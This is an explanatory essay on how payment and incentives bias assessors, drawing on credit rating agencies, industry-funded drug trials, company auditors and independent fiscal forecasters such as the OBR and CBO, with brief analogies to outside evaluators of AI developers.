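A credit rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Moody's and S&P, the two best-known agencies, used to charge investors for their ratings. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issue the bonds instead, and S&P followed in July 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) uses the gap between those dates to examine how the switch affected S&P's ratings.

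Jiang and colleagues compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. When only Moody's charged issuers, S&P's ratings were lower. After S&P started charging issuers too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. A general improvement in bond quality can't explain this, because it would have raised Moody's ratings too. The researchers put the average rise at about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to moving one bond in five up by a full category. That was worth roughly a tenth of a percentage point in interest to the issuer, or $51,000 a year in 1974.

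The rise was limited to bonds that would probably bring in higher fees or whose weaker credit gave the issuer more to gain. An update to S&P's methods in 1974 would not obviously explain this pattern. It is less clear from the study which ratings were more accurate, since S&P may have been too harsh when investors paid. Investors also have their own preferences, and those who already own a bond don't want it downgraded. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) reports preliminary evidence that investor-paid ratings can lean towards the client's position, though less so when the rated company has sophisticated investors.

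### The AAA ratings that failed

The most costly failures were in collateralized debt obligations (CDOs). A CDO pools loans or bonds and sells the right to their income in slices, called tranches. Holders of the senior tranche are paid first, so that tranche can get the top rating, AAA, even if much of the pool is risky. A bigger AAA tranche makes the deal more valuable to the bank that assembles it.

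In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, Griffin and Tang (2012) examined 916 CDOs using data from a leading rating agency. The agency often allowed a larger AAA tranche than its main model indicated. Before April 2007, 91.2% of the AAA-rated CDOs met only the agency's standard for AA, the next grade down. After accounting for both the larger tranches and the looser standard, Griffin and Tang calculated that the average AAA tranche had only enough protection for a BBB rating, three letter grades lower.

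In a 2009 draft of their paper, Griffin and Tang found that 84% of the adjustments went in the issuer's favour, though the published figures may differ. In the fifth of deals with the weakest model results, the model supported a AAA rating for 42.6% of the deal, but the agency gave that rating to 69.4%. The strongest fifth got almost no adjustment. The deal manager's experience, insurance and other protections didn't explain the pattern.

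The agencies' innocent explanation was that almost nobody saw the housing crash coming, as S&P's president told Congress in 2008. But CDOs with larger adjustments to the model's results were later downgraded more severely, which suggests that the agency's judgement had made its ratings less reliable than its model. The crash could explain some of this if it hit the weakest deals hardest, since those had also received the largest adjustments.

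A comparison within a single rating agency gives closer evidence of the role of incentives. *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?* (Griffin and Tang, 2011) compares the division that rated new collateralised debt obligations (CDOs) with the department that monitored them afterwards, which had different financial incentives. The ratings division made more favourable assumptions about the same CDOs than the monitoring department did. Deals that had benefited from especially favourable assumptions were more likely to be downgraded later. Both groups worked for the same company and presumably knew the same methods, so a difference in knowledge probably doesn't explain the gap.

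### Rating shopping

An issuer can get an inflated rating even if every agency is honest. Suppose a bond deserves AA, and each of three agencies has a 20% chance of mistakenly giving it AAA, independently of the others. An issuer that is assigned one agency and must accept its rating will get AAA 20% of the time. An issuer that can see all three ratings privately and publish only the best will get AAA 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³). Choosing among agencies in this way is called **rating shopping**. It is like publishing the best of several test runs, except that the issuer selects among assessors.

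Strict agencies also lose business when issuers shop for ratings. Suppose issuers pay only for a AAA, and choose at random if several agencies offer one. Each of the three honest agencies then wins about 16% of these deals. If one loosens its standards enough to overrate half of such bonds, it wins 41%, while each of its rivals drops to 14%. The chance that a bond gets a AAA from at least one agency rises to 68%. The other two then have a good commercial reason to loosen their standards as well. Economists call loosening standards to win business **rating catering**.

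CDO issuers were well placed to shop for favorable ratings. According to the 2009 draft, the banks that designed the deals had free access to the rating agencies' software, so they often knew the likely rating before asking for one. A bank that couldn't agree with an agency could pay a small fee to break the contract and try another.

Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, tested whether issuers were shopping for the most favourable rating or agencies were catering to issuers by loosening their standards. AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those with only one AAA rating. Shopping alone would predict the opposite, since the other agency might have refused to rate the single-rated tranches AAA. The agencies also adjusted their ratings upwards when a competitor's assumptions were more lenient, which looks like catering. A second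 opinion is therefore worth much less if both assessors are competing for the same client.

In 2008 the rating agencies agreed with New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, to charge for their work upfront. An agency could then earn something from a deal even if it gave an unwelcome rating. But it could still lose the issuer's next deal, which may matter more to an agency that repeatedly rates products from the same few banks.

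### How drug trials favour their sponsors

Drug companies pay for many of the trials that test their own products. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a systematic review published by Cochrane, examined whether this affects the results. It combined 75 papers that had compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies funded in other ways.

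Sponsored drug studies reported favourable efficacy results 1.27 times as often as independent ones, with a 95% interval of about 1.2 to 1.4. If half of independent studies favour a drug, then about 64% of sponsored ones would. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) gives a ratio of 1.34 for favourable conclusions. The conclusions of sponsored studies were also less likely to agree with their results, with a ratio of 0.83, though this figure comes from only six papers.

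A company can make its drug look better without falsifying data. It can test the drug against a placebo when doctors want to know whether it beats an existing treatment, or against too low a dose of a rival drug. It can measure the outcomes on which its drug is likely to do well. After the trial, it can choose a favorable analysis, leave a disappointing study unpublished, or write an upbeat summary of a mediocre result.

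The usual quality checks don't catch this. In the journal version of the review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2018), sponsored studies did no worse on randomisation, follow-up or the reporting of planned outcomes, and did better on blinding, which means keeping patients or researchers from knowing who gets which treatment. These checks assess whether a trial answered its question properly, and a sponsor can do that while picking a question that suits it. A reader who checks only whether an AI developer ran its tests correctly could be misled in the same way.

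An innocent explanation is possible here too, since companies may mostly pay for trials of drugs they have good reason to think will work. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, avoided this problem by comparing different trials that tested the same psychiatric drugs against the same alternatives. A drug looked substantially more effective when its manufacturer had sponsored the trial. Observable differences between the trials didn't explain the gap. Oostrom told ScienceBlog that most of it arose because manufacturers' trials were more likely to be published if the results favored the manufacturer's drug.

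This is encouraging, because it is easier to make companies publish all their trials than to make them stop paying for trials. Oostrom thinks preregistration may help. Researchers must list a trial on a public register, and often must report its results, so others can notice if it is never published. Publishing the plan for a trial may not be enough. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that the results favoured the sponsor in 90% of industry-sponsored trials with a publicly available protocol and 84% of those without one, a difference that could easily be chance. Both percentages are likely to be higher than for drug trials in general, because trials with favourable results probably get cited more.

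### Rules for company auditors

Financial regulators have mostly left companies to choose and pay their own auditors, and have tried to limit the conflict of interest with other rules. In the United States, the main reform was the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed the collapse of the energy company Enron. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about $25 million from auditing the company in 2000 and about $27 million from other work for it. The act took the hiring of auditors away from managers, whose accounts were under review, and gave it to a committee of independent directors. It also restricted the consulting that auditors could do for companies they audited, made audit partners rotate and created a body to inspect audit firms.

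Auditors can no longer sell their audit clients certain other services, such as bookkeeping or the design of financial software. The evidence that such work corrupts audits is mixed. In 2002, Richard Frankel, Marilyn Johnson and Karen Nelson found that companies which paid their auditors relatively more for other services made more use of accounting estimates that can make profits look better. That same year, Mark DeFond, K. Raghunandan and K. R. Subramanyam found no link between these fees and an auditor's willingness to warn that a client might go out of business. The effect may be hard to find partly because the audit fee already gives auditors a reason to please their clients, and a ban on consulting leaves that fee in place.

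**Rotation.** The partner in charge of an audit must hand over to a colleague after five years, but the company can keep the same audit firm indefinitely. Three former SEC chairmen testified in favour of making companies change firms, but Congress didn't adopt the idea. Some evidence suggests that changing partners helps. Clive Lennox, Xi Wu and Tianyu Zhang reported in 2014 that Chinese auditors corrected their clients' draft accounts more often in a departing partner's last year and a new partner's first. A partner who knows that someone else will soon go through the files has a reason to be careful. But the improvement was concentrated around the handover, and the new partner still works for a firm that wants to keep the client. Gujarat's old system was stricter and required the whole firm to leave after three years. Its auditors still produced false reports on a large scale, probably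 because the next firm also depended on the plant for its fee.

**Inspection.** The act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a private non-profit that registers audit firms, inspects their work, investigates misconduct and can fine them. Listed companies and brokers must pay fees to fund it, but they can't choose its inspectors. These inspectors are the closest thing in company auditing to the engineers who re-measured pollution in Gujarat, although they review an auditor's files rather than redo the audit.

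The evidence for inspection seems stronger than the evidence for the other two remedies. Some foreign governments refused to let the board inspect auditors in their countries, even when the auditors' clients had shares listed in the United States. In a 2016 study, Phillip Lamoreaux used these refusals to compare auditors the board could inspect with auditors it couldn't. The auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might fail and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls, even though clients still chose and paid them. Governments didn't grant or refuse access at random, so other differences between countries may explain part of the gap.

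## How accurate are independent fiscal forecasters?

Companies still mostly choose and pay their auditors, but some governments have moved fiscal forecasting from the finance ministry to a separate public body. These bodies make large errors, usually about as large as those of private economists. Their forecasts seem less biased towards what ministers want to hear, although Britain's forecasts for a few years ahead have still been too optimistic.

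### Why ministers like optimistic forecasts

A government that forecasts high tax revenue can promise tax cuts or new spending without showing how it will pay for them. If the revenue doesn't arrive, the shortfall may be the next government's problem. *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (Frankel, 2011) gives the example of a 2001 White House forecast that US budget surpluses would total nearly $5 trillion over the next ten years. The forecast helped persuade Congress to approve long-term tax cuts and spending increases, but the outlook soon swung to a deficit of about $5 trillion.

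Even in this example, a badly wrong forecast doesn't prove that the forecaster had a motive. In January 2001 the independent Congressional Budget Office (CBO) had itself projected a ten-year surplus of $5.6 trillion. Its projection assumed that existing laws would stay in place, and it later attributed most of the swing from surpluses to deficits to new legislation.

Fiscal rules give governments another reason to forecast optimistically. If a rule requires a small deficit in three years' time, ministers can avoid the pain of raising taxes by predicting faster growth. Before 2010, Britain's Treasury produced the forecasts that determined whether the government was meeting its own rules. Critics thought the Treasury started from the result it wanted and adjusted the forecast to fit, according to *The OBR* (Curtice, Smith and Stone, 2026), a submission to Parliament from the Resolution Foundation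 think tank. Governments sometimes have a reason to be pessimistic instead. Canada overestimated its deficits from 1994 to 2004, perhaps because it had promised a balanced budget and wanted a margin for error.

### Bias and accuracy

Economists score forecasts in two main ways. For government borrowing, let the error in year $t$ be actual borrowing minus forecast borrowing, so that a positive error means the forecast was too optimistic. Over $n$ years:

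$$\text{mean error} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} e_t \qquad\qquad \text{mean absolute error} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} |e_t|$$

The mean error measures **bias**, because errors in opposite directions cancel out, while the mean absolute error measures **accuracy**, because it counts only the size of each miss. All figures in this invented example are percentages of GDP.

| Year | Actual borrowing | A's forecast | A's error | B's forecast | B's error |
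|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 1.0 | +2.0 | 2.5 | +0.5 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 6.0 | −2.0 | 3.5 | +0.5 |
| 3 | 5.0 | 2.0 | +3.0 | 4.0 | +1.0 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 6.0 | −3.0 | 2.5 | +0.5 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 1.5 | +0.5 |
| Mean error | | | 0.0 | | +0.6 |
| Mean absolute error | | | 2.0 | | 0.6 |

Most users would be better off with forecaster B, which is biased but fairly accurate, than with A, which is unbiased but inaccurate. B would be especially useful to those who knew about the bias, because adding 0.6 to each of its forecasts would cut the average miss to 0.16. No such correction would help with A. But B's errors accumulate, while A's cancel out over the five years. A government that relied on B without correcting for the bias would end the period with debt higher than planned by 3% of GDP.

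Five years is also too short to establish that A is unbiased. A's errors vary so much that a 95% interval for its true bias runs from about −3 to +3. Real fiscal records are longer, but a single recession or pandemic can still dominate them.

### Official forecasts in 33 countries

In 2006 Lars Jonung and Martin Larch found that European Union governments, except Britain's, tended to overestimate economic growth when they drew up their budgets. According to Frankel, the tendency was especially strong in Germany and Italy, and Italy's forecasts were too high by an average of about 0.6 percentage points a year.

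Frankel's study covered 33 countries, 26 of them European. On average, governments overestimated their budget balance by 0.2% of GDP one year ahead, 0.8% two years ahead and 1.5% three years ahead. An unbiased forecaster's errors should average about zero at every horizon, even though individual errors are normally larger at longer ones. Frankel suggests that the bias grows with the horizon because greater uncertainty leaves more room for wishful thinking.

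Much of the bias in budget forecasts came from growth forecasts, which were too high by 0.4, 1.1 and 1.8 points over the same horizons. Frankel estimates that each point by which growth falls short of the forecast worsens the budget balance by about half a percent of GDP. On that estimate, optimism about growth would account for nearly all the budget bias at one year and a bit more than half at three. The rest may include spending that rose after ministers had set their plans.

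The bias in official forecasts was worse during booms and in euro countries, where a rule caps deficits at 3% of GDP. Frankel's *Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts* reports that most of the euro countries that broke the cap predicted every year until the crisis of 2010 that they would soon be back under it. The rule seems to have made forecasts less honest when the governments it constrained also wrote them.

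British and American forecasts made three years ahead were too optimistic by around 3% of GDP. That was about the size of the two countries' average deficits, so in effect both governments kept predicting that the deficit would disappear. The British forecasts came from the Treasury. Yet studies with data ending in the early 2000s had found British forecasts too pessimistic, so the result depends heavily on which years a researcher includes. Frankel's data include the 2008 financial crisis, which hardly any forecaster predicted, so some of the average error is probably bad luck.

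In 2019 Roel Beetsma and co-authors found that countries with a fiscal council (another name for an independent fiscal institution) tended to have more accurate and less optimistic budget forecasts, and complied better with their fiscal rules.

### Britain before and after 2010

The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) took over the British government's official forecasts in 2010, and the law requires it to assess their accuracy every year. The OBR's *Forecast evaluation report* (2022) compares its record with the previous 20 years of Treasury forecasts. Excluding the pandemic years, 75% of the OBR's borrowing forecasts and 69% of its growth forecasts had smaller errors than the Treasury's median error. A forecaster no better than the Treasury would have beaten that median about 50% of the time, as the OBR did on tax receipts.

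Including the pandemic makes the comparison depend on the choice of average:

| Size of error in growth forecasts (percentage points) | One year ahead | Three years ahead | Five years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury, median | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| OBR, median | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Treasury, mean | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| OBR, mean | 1.4 | 2.4 | 4.0 |

The median is probably the better guide to skill, since nobody in 2016 could have forecast the lockdowns of 2020. Even by that measure, the OBR's five-year forecasts were less accurate than the Treasury's. Leaving out the pandemic is a little unfair to the Treasury, because its 20 years still include the financial crisis. The OBR also assesses its own accuracy. When statisticians reclassify an item of public spending, for example, the OBR adjusts its old forecasts and tends to assume that it would have predicted that item correctly. This may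 make its record look slightly better, but the OBR publishes the individual errors, so outsiders can make their own calculations.

For years up to 2019-20, the OBR's borrowing forecasts were slightly too pessimistic one year ahead, by an average of 0.2% of GDP. Three years ahead, they were too optimistic by an average of 0.9%, with a mean absolute error of 1.0%, so nearly all the error was in one direction. Five years ahead, all 12 forecasts were too optimistic, by an average of 2.2%. The OBR was therefore more like forecaster B than forecaster A. These forecasts overlap and cover only a few years, so they are much weaker evidence than 12 independent misses would be. The three-year bias is also far smaller than the roughly 3% that Frankel found for Britain, though his figure includes the financial crisis.

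Some of the remaining optimism came from ministers. Parliament requires the OBR to base its forecasts on the government's stated policies, even if few people expect the government to stick to them. Before the pandemic, its errors in forecasting spending grew largely because governments kept announcing spending increases after the 2016 Brexit referendum. Tom Josephs, a member of the committee that runs the OBR, told the Lords Economic Affairs Committee's inquiry *The UK's fiscal framework* (2025) that five-year rules had made the requirement easy to exploit. The last two or three years of the forecast often had no detailed spending plans, so governments could enter whatever figure met the rule. An outside evaluator of AI could have a similar problem if it had to accept a developer's description of safeguards that didn't exist yet.

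### Are private forecasters any better?

Private forecasters made much the same mistakes as the OBR. According to the OBR's July 2025 evaluation, as quoted by the financial news service MNI, the OBR has on average since 2010 underestimated growth by 0.4 percentage points one year ahead and overestimated it by 0.7 points five years ahead. Outside forecasters underestimated it by 0.5 points one year ahead and overestimated it by 0.6 points five years ahead.

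Most of these outside forecasters had no fiscal rule to meet, so the shared optimism probably came from a common belief that growth would return to its old rate, not from pressure by ministers. Some of them may also have been influenced by the OBR's forecasts. A bias shared among stock analysts was harder to explain as an honest mistake, because the unaffiliated analysts might also have been hoping for banking business.

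The OBR's *Forecast evaluation report* (2026) covers the financial year 2024-25, when the government borrowed £152 billion. In March 2024, weeks before the year began, the OBR had forecast £87 billion. Inflation and interest rates stayed higher than it expected, and a new government raised departmental spending that autumn. Outside forecasters, who were free to guess at future policy, did slightly better one year ahead and slightly worse two years ahead:

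| | OBR | Average of outside forecasters | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowing in 2024-25, forecast one year ahead (% of GDP) | 3.0 | 3.4 | 5.2 |
| Borrowing in 2024-25, forecast two years ahead (% of GDP) | 2.9 | 2.7 | 5.2 |
| Growth in 2024, forecast one year ahead (%) | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| Growth in 2024, forecast two years ahead (%) | 1.8 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

The OBR came closest to actual borrowing with a scenario from July 2020, early in the pandemic, which was £36 billion too low. Spending turned out £216 billion higher than in the scenario and receipts £180 billion higher, so the scenario came close mostly by luck, because the two errors largely offset each other. This is a good reason to score the components of a forecast as well as the headline figure.

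Laura Gardiner, the OBR's chief of staff, told the Lords Economic Affairs Committee that nobody should expect the OBR to beat the average of outside forecasters. This is reasonable, since averaging many forecasts cancels out some of their individual errors, but it means the case for the OBR can't depend on its forecasts being more accurate than that average.

### A model that kept expecting a recovery

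Oxford-based forecasting specialists Castle, Hendry and Martinez (2026) argue in *Improving Forecasting Accuracy at the OBR* that the OBR's errors are systematic. Their main evidence is that its forecasts of productivity, or output per hour worked, have been persistently too high since 2010. Productivity strongly affects future tax revenue. They blame the large economic model behind the forecasts. The Treasury first built this model in the 1970s and handed it over to the OBR in 2010.

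They illustrate the fault with a much simpler model. Suppose growth tends to return to a long-run average $\mu$. If growth is now $y_T$, the forecast for $h$ years ahead is

$$\hat{y}_{T+h} = \mu + \rho^h (y_T - \mu),$$

where $\rho$, a number between 0 and 1, determines how slowly growth returns to the average. Say the model has learned from past data that $\mu$ is 2% and $\rho$ is 0.5, but a crisis has permanently lowered average growth to 0.5%. Starting from 0.5%, the model will forecast 1.25% next year, 1.63% the year after and 1.81% in the third year. If nobody updates $\mu$, the model will predict the same recovery again the following year, and its longer-range forecasts will be too high by almost 1.5 points every time.

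Castle and colleagues propose an alternative method that adapts quickly after such a shift because it bases forecasts on an average of the previous two years. They compared the two methods by root mean square error, which is like mean absolute error but gives large errors more weight. On data up to early 2020, their method was substantially more accurate for forecasts more than about five quarters ahead. On data up to 2025, the two methods were similarly accurate up to about ten quarters ahead, and beyond that theirs was more accurate by a growing margin.

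Castle, Hendry and Martinez (2026) invented the method that wins the comparison in *Why does the OBR keep making large forecasting errors*, so they have a stake in the result. The comparison also covers a period in which productivity never recovered, which favours a method that doesn't predict recoveries. If productivity growth did pick up, their two-year average would be slow to reflect it, and the method can't estimate the effect of a new tax. Still, their diagnosis fits the pattern of small errors at first and large optimistic ones later. They recommend using their method as a check on the existing model, which seems sensible and easy to do.

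The OBR doesn't seem to have replied to them directly. It had explained its approach to productivity in a briefing paper in November 2025, about two months before their submission. A few weeks after that paper, David Miles, another member of the OBR's committee, told the Lords that being unbiased matters most, and that an unbiased forecaster can still miss by a lot when shocks occur. Both points are true, but they don't answer this criticism, because a decade of productivity errors in the same direction looks like bias.

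Chancellors benefited from the optimistic forecasts, which made their plans look affordable. But the OBR could have produced the forecasts in good faith, without political pressure, by using a model it had inherited. Similarly, an AI evaluator that borrowed a developer's test software could miss any problems the software fails to detect.

### The Congressional Budget Office

The CBO works for Congress, and the president's Office of Management and Budget makes separate forecasts for the administration, so researchers can compare an independent forecaster with a political one over the same years. John Frendreis and Raymond Tatalovich made this comparison in 2000. Frankel reports that they found administrations less accurate than the CBO on growth, inflation and unemployment.

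In its own reviews, which go back to forecasts from the early 1980s, the CBO has generally found that its economic forecasts were about as accurate as the administration's and those of the Blue Chip consensus, an average of private forecasts. The CBO's advantage therefore looks modest. However, administrations assume Congress will pass their proposals, while the CBO assumes current law, so part of any difference reflects what each was trying to predict. The administration also knows the CBO will publish its own figures, which may keep the administration's forecasts more honest. If so, the comparison understates the CBO's value.

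### Do these bodies make government borrowing cheaper?

Investors might lend at lower interest rates to a government whose figures they trust. Curtice and colleagues cite studies in which effective fiscal rules, monitored by an independent institution, lower borrowing costs by 1.2 to 1.8 percentage points on average. They multiply that reduction by Britain's total government debt, roughly £3 trillion, to get a saving of £37 billion to £55 billion a year.

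This figure is probably much too high an estimate of the OBR's value. It covers a package of rules and monitoring, and the cited studies appear from their titles to be mainly about rules. The calculation also assumes that an average across many countries applies to Britain. Central government paid about £106 billion in debt interest in 2024-25, so the estimate implies that the bill would have been a third to a half larger without the package. Much of the debt also carries interest rates fixed years ago, so a loss of trust would take a long time to have its full effect.

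Curtice and colleagues see further support in the "mini-budget" of September 2022, when the government announced large unfunded tax cuts without an OBR forecast. Interest rates on long-term government debt rose by more than a percentage point within days. But investors were reacting to the tax cuts as well as the missing forecast, and forced bond sales by pension funds pushed rates up further. The episode suggests that sidelining the forecaster can worsen a loss of confidence, but it doesn't show by how much.

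### Do the bodies cause honest forecasts?

Nobody has assigned fiscal councils to countries at random, as the researchers in Gujarat did with auditors. A government that already wants honest figures is more likely to create a council and listen to it. Such a government might have forecast better and borrowed more cheaply even without a council. Studies of AI evaluators will have the same problem if the developers that invite strict evaluators were already careful.

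Some countries have avoided optimistic bias without an independent forecaster. In Frankel's data, government departments produced the official forecasts in Canada, New Zealand and South Africa, and those forecasts were too pessimistic on average.

The best evidence that such bodies have an effect comes from changes within a country. Chile created new budget institutions in 2000 that insulated its forecasts from politicians. The official forecasts that Frankel examined weren't too optimistic, even in booms, and he credits the institutions for this. But Chile is a single case, and the high copper prices of the mid-2000s would have made almost any revenue forecast look cautious.

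Britain's change in 2010 is more informative because the main change was who had the final say. The OBR kept the Treasury's model and still relies on analysts across government. The median size of errors in borrowing forecasts three years ahead then fell from 1.7% of GDP to 1.1%, and the bias seems to have fallen too. The two periods had different shocks, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Laura van Geest, who used to run the Dutch independent forecaster, told a House of Commons committee that independent bodies are under less pressure to be optimistic. She had an interest in saying so, but the British figures are consistent with this explanation.

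## What keeps fiscal forecasters independent?

Most laws that protect fiscal forecasters make interference visible but not impossible. Firing the head of a forecasting body is a public act, so governments that dislike a forecaster have tended to target its funding or its access to data, or to stop relying on its figures. The Dutch forecaster has weak legal protection but is still widely trusted, so habit and reputation probably matter about as much as the law.

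### Three forecasters compared

Parliament created the OBR through the *Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011*. The CBO's powers come from a 1974 law, now in title 2 of the U.S. Code, starting at section 601. The Netherlands Bureau for Economic Policy Analysis (CPB), founded in 1945, belongs to the Ministry of Economic Affairs.

| | OBR (Britain) | CBO (United States) | CPB (Netherlands) |
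|---|---|---|---|
| Main job | Official economic and budget forecasts; checks the government against its fiscal rules | Forecasts and cost estimates for Congress | Official economic forecast; the government makes its own budget forecast |
| Who appoints the head | The Chancellor, with the consent of the Commons Treasury Committee | The Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate | The government, on the economics minister's proposal |
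| Term | Five years, at most twice | Four years | Usually up to seven years |
| Who can dismiss the head | The Chancellor, with the committee's consent | Either House, by resolution | The government |
| Funding | Part of the Treasury's budget | Yearly vote of Congress | Part of the ministry's budget |
| Government data | Legal right to whatever it reasonably needs | Legal right to whatever the director finds necessary | Ministries supply it |
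| Publication | Must publish its own reports | Publishes its estimates, but keeps early ones confidential until a bill is public | Publishes on a regular yearly timetable |
| Policy advice | May not study alternatives to government policy | Analyses options, recommends none | Analyses options and party manifestos |

Either House of Congress can remove the CBO's director on its own by resolution, and the statute doesn't require a reason. The head of the OBR is better protected, because the Chancellor needs the Treasury Committee's consent to appoint or dismiss them. According to the Treasury Committee's *The Office for Budget Responsibility* (2026), George Osborne, the Chancellor who set up the OBR, wanted the committee to have this veto so that nobody could doubt the OBR's independence.

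In day-to-day work, though, the CBO keeps more distance than the OBR from the people it checks. Douglas Elmendorf, a former CBO director, told the Treasury Committee in May 2026 that his analysts often talked to civil servants in the executive branch, but that he never spoke to the president's budget director or political appointees, to avoid any risk of pressure. The CBO has more than five times the OBR's staff, including about ten people who work at least partly on its basic revenue forecast. The OBR relies on analysts in government departments for much of this work. Elmendorf favoured giving the OBR the money to forecast tax revenue itself. He didn't expect this to improve the forecasts, but thought it would separate them more clearly from the government's view.

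The Treasury also writes the *Charter for Budget Responsibility*, which can include guidance to the OBR on matters such as when to publish. Under the 2011 Act, the Commons must approve any new version, and the Treasury may not use the Charter to prescribe forecasting methods.

A general right to data doesn't always give forecasters secure access. Until 2024, US agencies didn't have to give the CBO material if disclosing it would break the law. Congress then gave the CBO access to such material as long as the office keeps it confidential, and no later law can limit this access unless it does so explicitly.

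The CPB appears to have the weakest formal independence, since it sits inside a ministry that also funds it. Instructions issued by the prime minister in 2012 forbid ministers to direct its methods or findings, but another prime minister could rewrite them. Even so, Dutch parties voluntarily spend months having the CPB cost their election manifestos. Laura van Geest, who used to run the CPB, told the committee that this is like playing football against Germany, because a party can lose by doing it badly but hardly ever wins. The parties' willingness to take part probably protects the CPB more than the instructions do, because a minister who distorted the figures would be damaging a service that rival parties also use.

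### The OECD's principles

The OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, adopted 22 principles for these bodies in February 2014. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Principles for Independent Fiscal Institutions* (2014) groups them under nine headings:

- **Local ownership.** The body needs support across the political spectrum, and countries shouldn't simply copy a foreign model.
- **Independence and non-partisanship.** Leaders should be chosen on merit, for terms that ideally don't follow the electoral cycle. They should be free to hire and fire staff, and the law should say how they can be dismissed.
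- **Mandate.** Legislation should define the body's tasks and let it start studies on its own initiative.
- **Resources.** Funding should match the mandate, and commitments over several years can give extra protection.
- **Relationship with the legislature.** Reports should reach parliament in time for debate, and parliament may also have a say in the body's budget and leadership.
- **Access to information.** The law should guarantee full and timely access and spell out any exceptions.
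- **Transparency.** The body should publish its reports, data and methods in its own name, with major release dates set in advance.
- **Communications.** It can't force a government to do anything, so it needs the press and public to listen.
- **External evaluation.** Outside experts should review its work.

The principles aren't binding, and they don't recommend that every country set up such a body. The OECD hasn't revised them. Its 2022 review found that they were widely applied, with the most progress on access to information and external evaluation. It also found too little evidence on how much money is enough. The next review is due in 2027.

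The OBR's bar on studying alternative policies is unusually strict by the OECD's standards. The OECD's principles would keep fiscal bodies out of policy-making, but they allow analysis of selected issues, and a footnote mentions the CPB's work on manifestos without criticism. The OBR's funding falls short of the OECD's standards. Curtice and colleagues say it is one of only five of the OECD's 35 fiscal bodies that negotiate their budgets like any government department. They call this a conflict of interest because the money comes out of the Treasury's own allocation.

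The European Union has turned some of these ideas into law. A directive of April 2024 requires member states to have independent fiscal institutions with stable resources, access to information and leaders chosen for their expertise. Governments can still try to do the minimum. The Network of EU Independent Fiscal Institutions' *Statement on the draft government proposal on the management of public finances* urged Finland not to lower its standards when it moved fiscal monitoring from the national audit office to a new body. The network represents the bodies that such rules protect, so it was likely to object to any loosening.

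### Which safeguards improve the results?

The evidence on particular safeguards is thin. In 2014 the IMF economists Xavier Debrun and Tidiane Kinda found that simply having a fiscal council wasn't associated with stronger public finances. Councils did seem to help if they were independent of politicians, monitored fiscal rules and had a strong presence in the media. But these features tend to occur together, so it is hard to tell which ones help.

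*EU Independent Fiscal Institutions* found that these bodies' resources varied far more than their mandates did, so some were trying to do much the same job with far less money. The study suggests that better access to information, closer links with parliaments and a working duty on governments to explain themselves would help too. It assessed how effective the institutions could be, and doesn't show that countries with these features forecast better.

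The OBR scores 3.08 out of 4 on an OECD index of how well fiscal bodies are set up to promote sustainable public finances, compared with an average of 1.79. The index measures features such as independence and communications, so a body could score well and still make poor forecasts.

Van Geest thinks the greatest danger is a shortage of money, because everyone notices when a minister fires the head of a fiscal body, while an underfunded body's work slowly gets worse until it loses its reputation. She led an outside review of the OBR, published in February 2025, which recommended that a Chancellor planning major cuts inform the Treasury Committee. The review also found that the upkeep of the OBR's models was at risk because urgent work kept displacing it. A funding squeeze would make this problem worse, and outsiders would struggle to see the damage in any one forecast.

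### Publishing an evaluation of past forecasts

The 2011 Act requires the OBR to publish a yearly evaluation of its forecasts. In it, the OBR divides each error among three causes: policies announced after the forecast, mistakes in forecasting the economy, and misjudgments of how much tax or spending a given economy would produce.

This split lets the forecaster show that it wasn't to blame when borrowing overshoots because ministers raised spending. If its own model was wrong, it has to say so in a document that its critics will read. Having to publish every year also removes one form of selective reporting, because the forecaster can't wait for a year when its forecasts were accurate.

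The duty has limits because the OBR evaluates its own forecasts, and a poor result has no automatic consequences. The OBR remained too optimistic about productivity even after publishing evaluations for a decade.

Outside reviews fill part of the gap. The OBR's non-executive members must appoint someone to review it at least once every five years, as a Treasury minister explained in Parallel Parliament's *Office for Budget Responsibility* (2025). It isn't ideal that the OBR's own members choose the reviewer, but the choice isn't left to the ministers whose plans depend on the forecasts.

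### Comply or explain

Under a "comply or explain" rule, a government must either accept the fiscal body's published assessment or publicly explain why it disagrees, usually to parliament and by a deadline. Ireland's finance minister, for instance, has two months to give the Dáil (the lower house) reasons for rejecting the Fiscal Council's assessment of whether the government has kept to its budget rules. The 2024 EU directive has a similar two-month rule.

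In 2018, Italy's Parliamentary Budget Office refused to endorse the government's forecast of 1.5% growth for 2019. The finance minister, Giovanni Tria, defended the forecast before parliament and kept it in the budget plan. The government cut it to 1% that December, after a dispute with the European Commission, and the economy then grew by about half a percent or less. The office's refusal didn't make the government back down, and the Commission had far more power to do so. But a year later, anyone could check whose judgement had been better.

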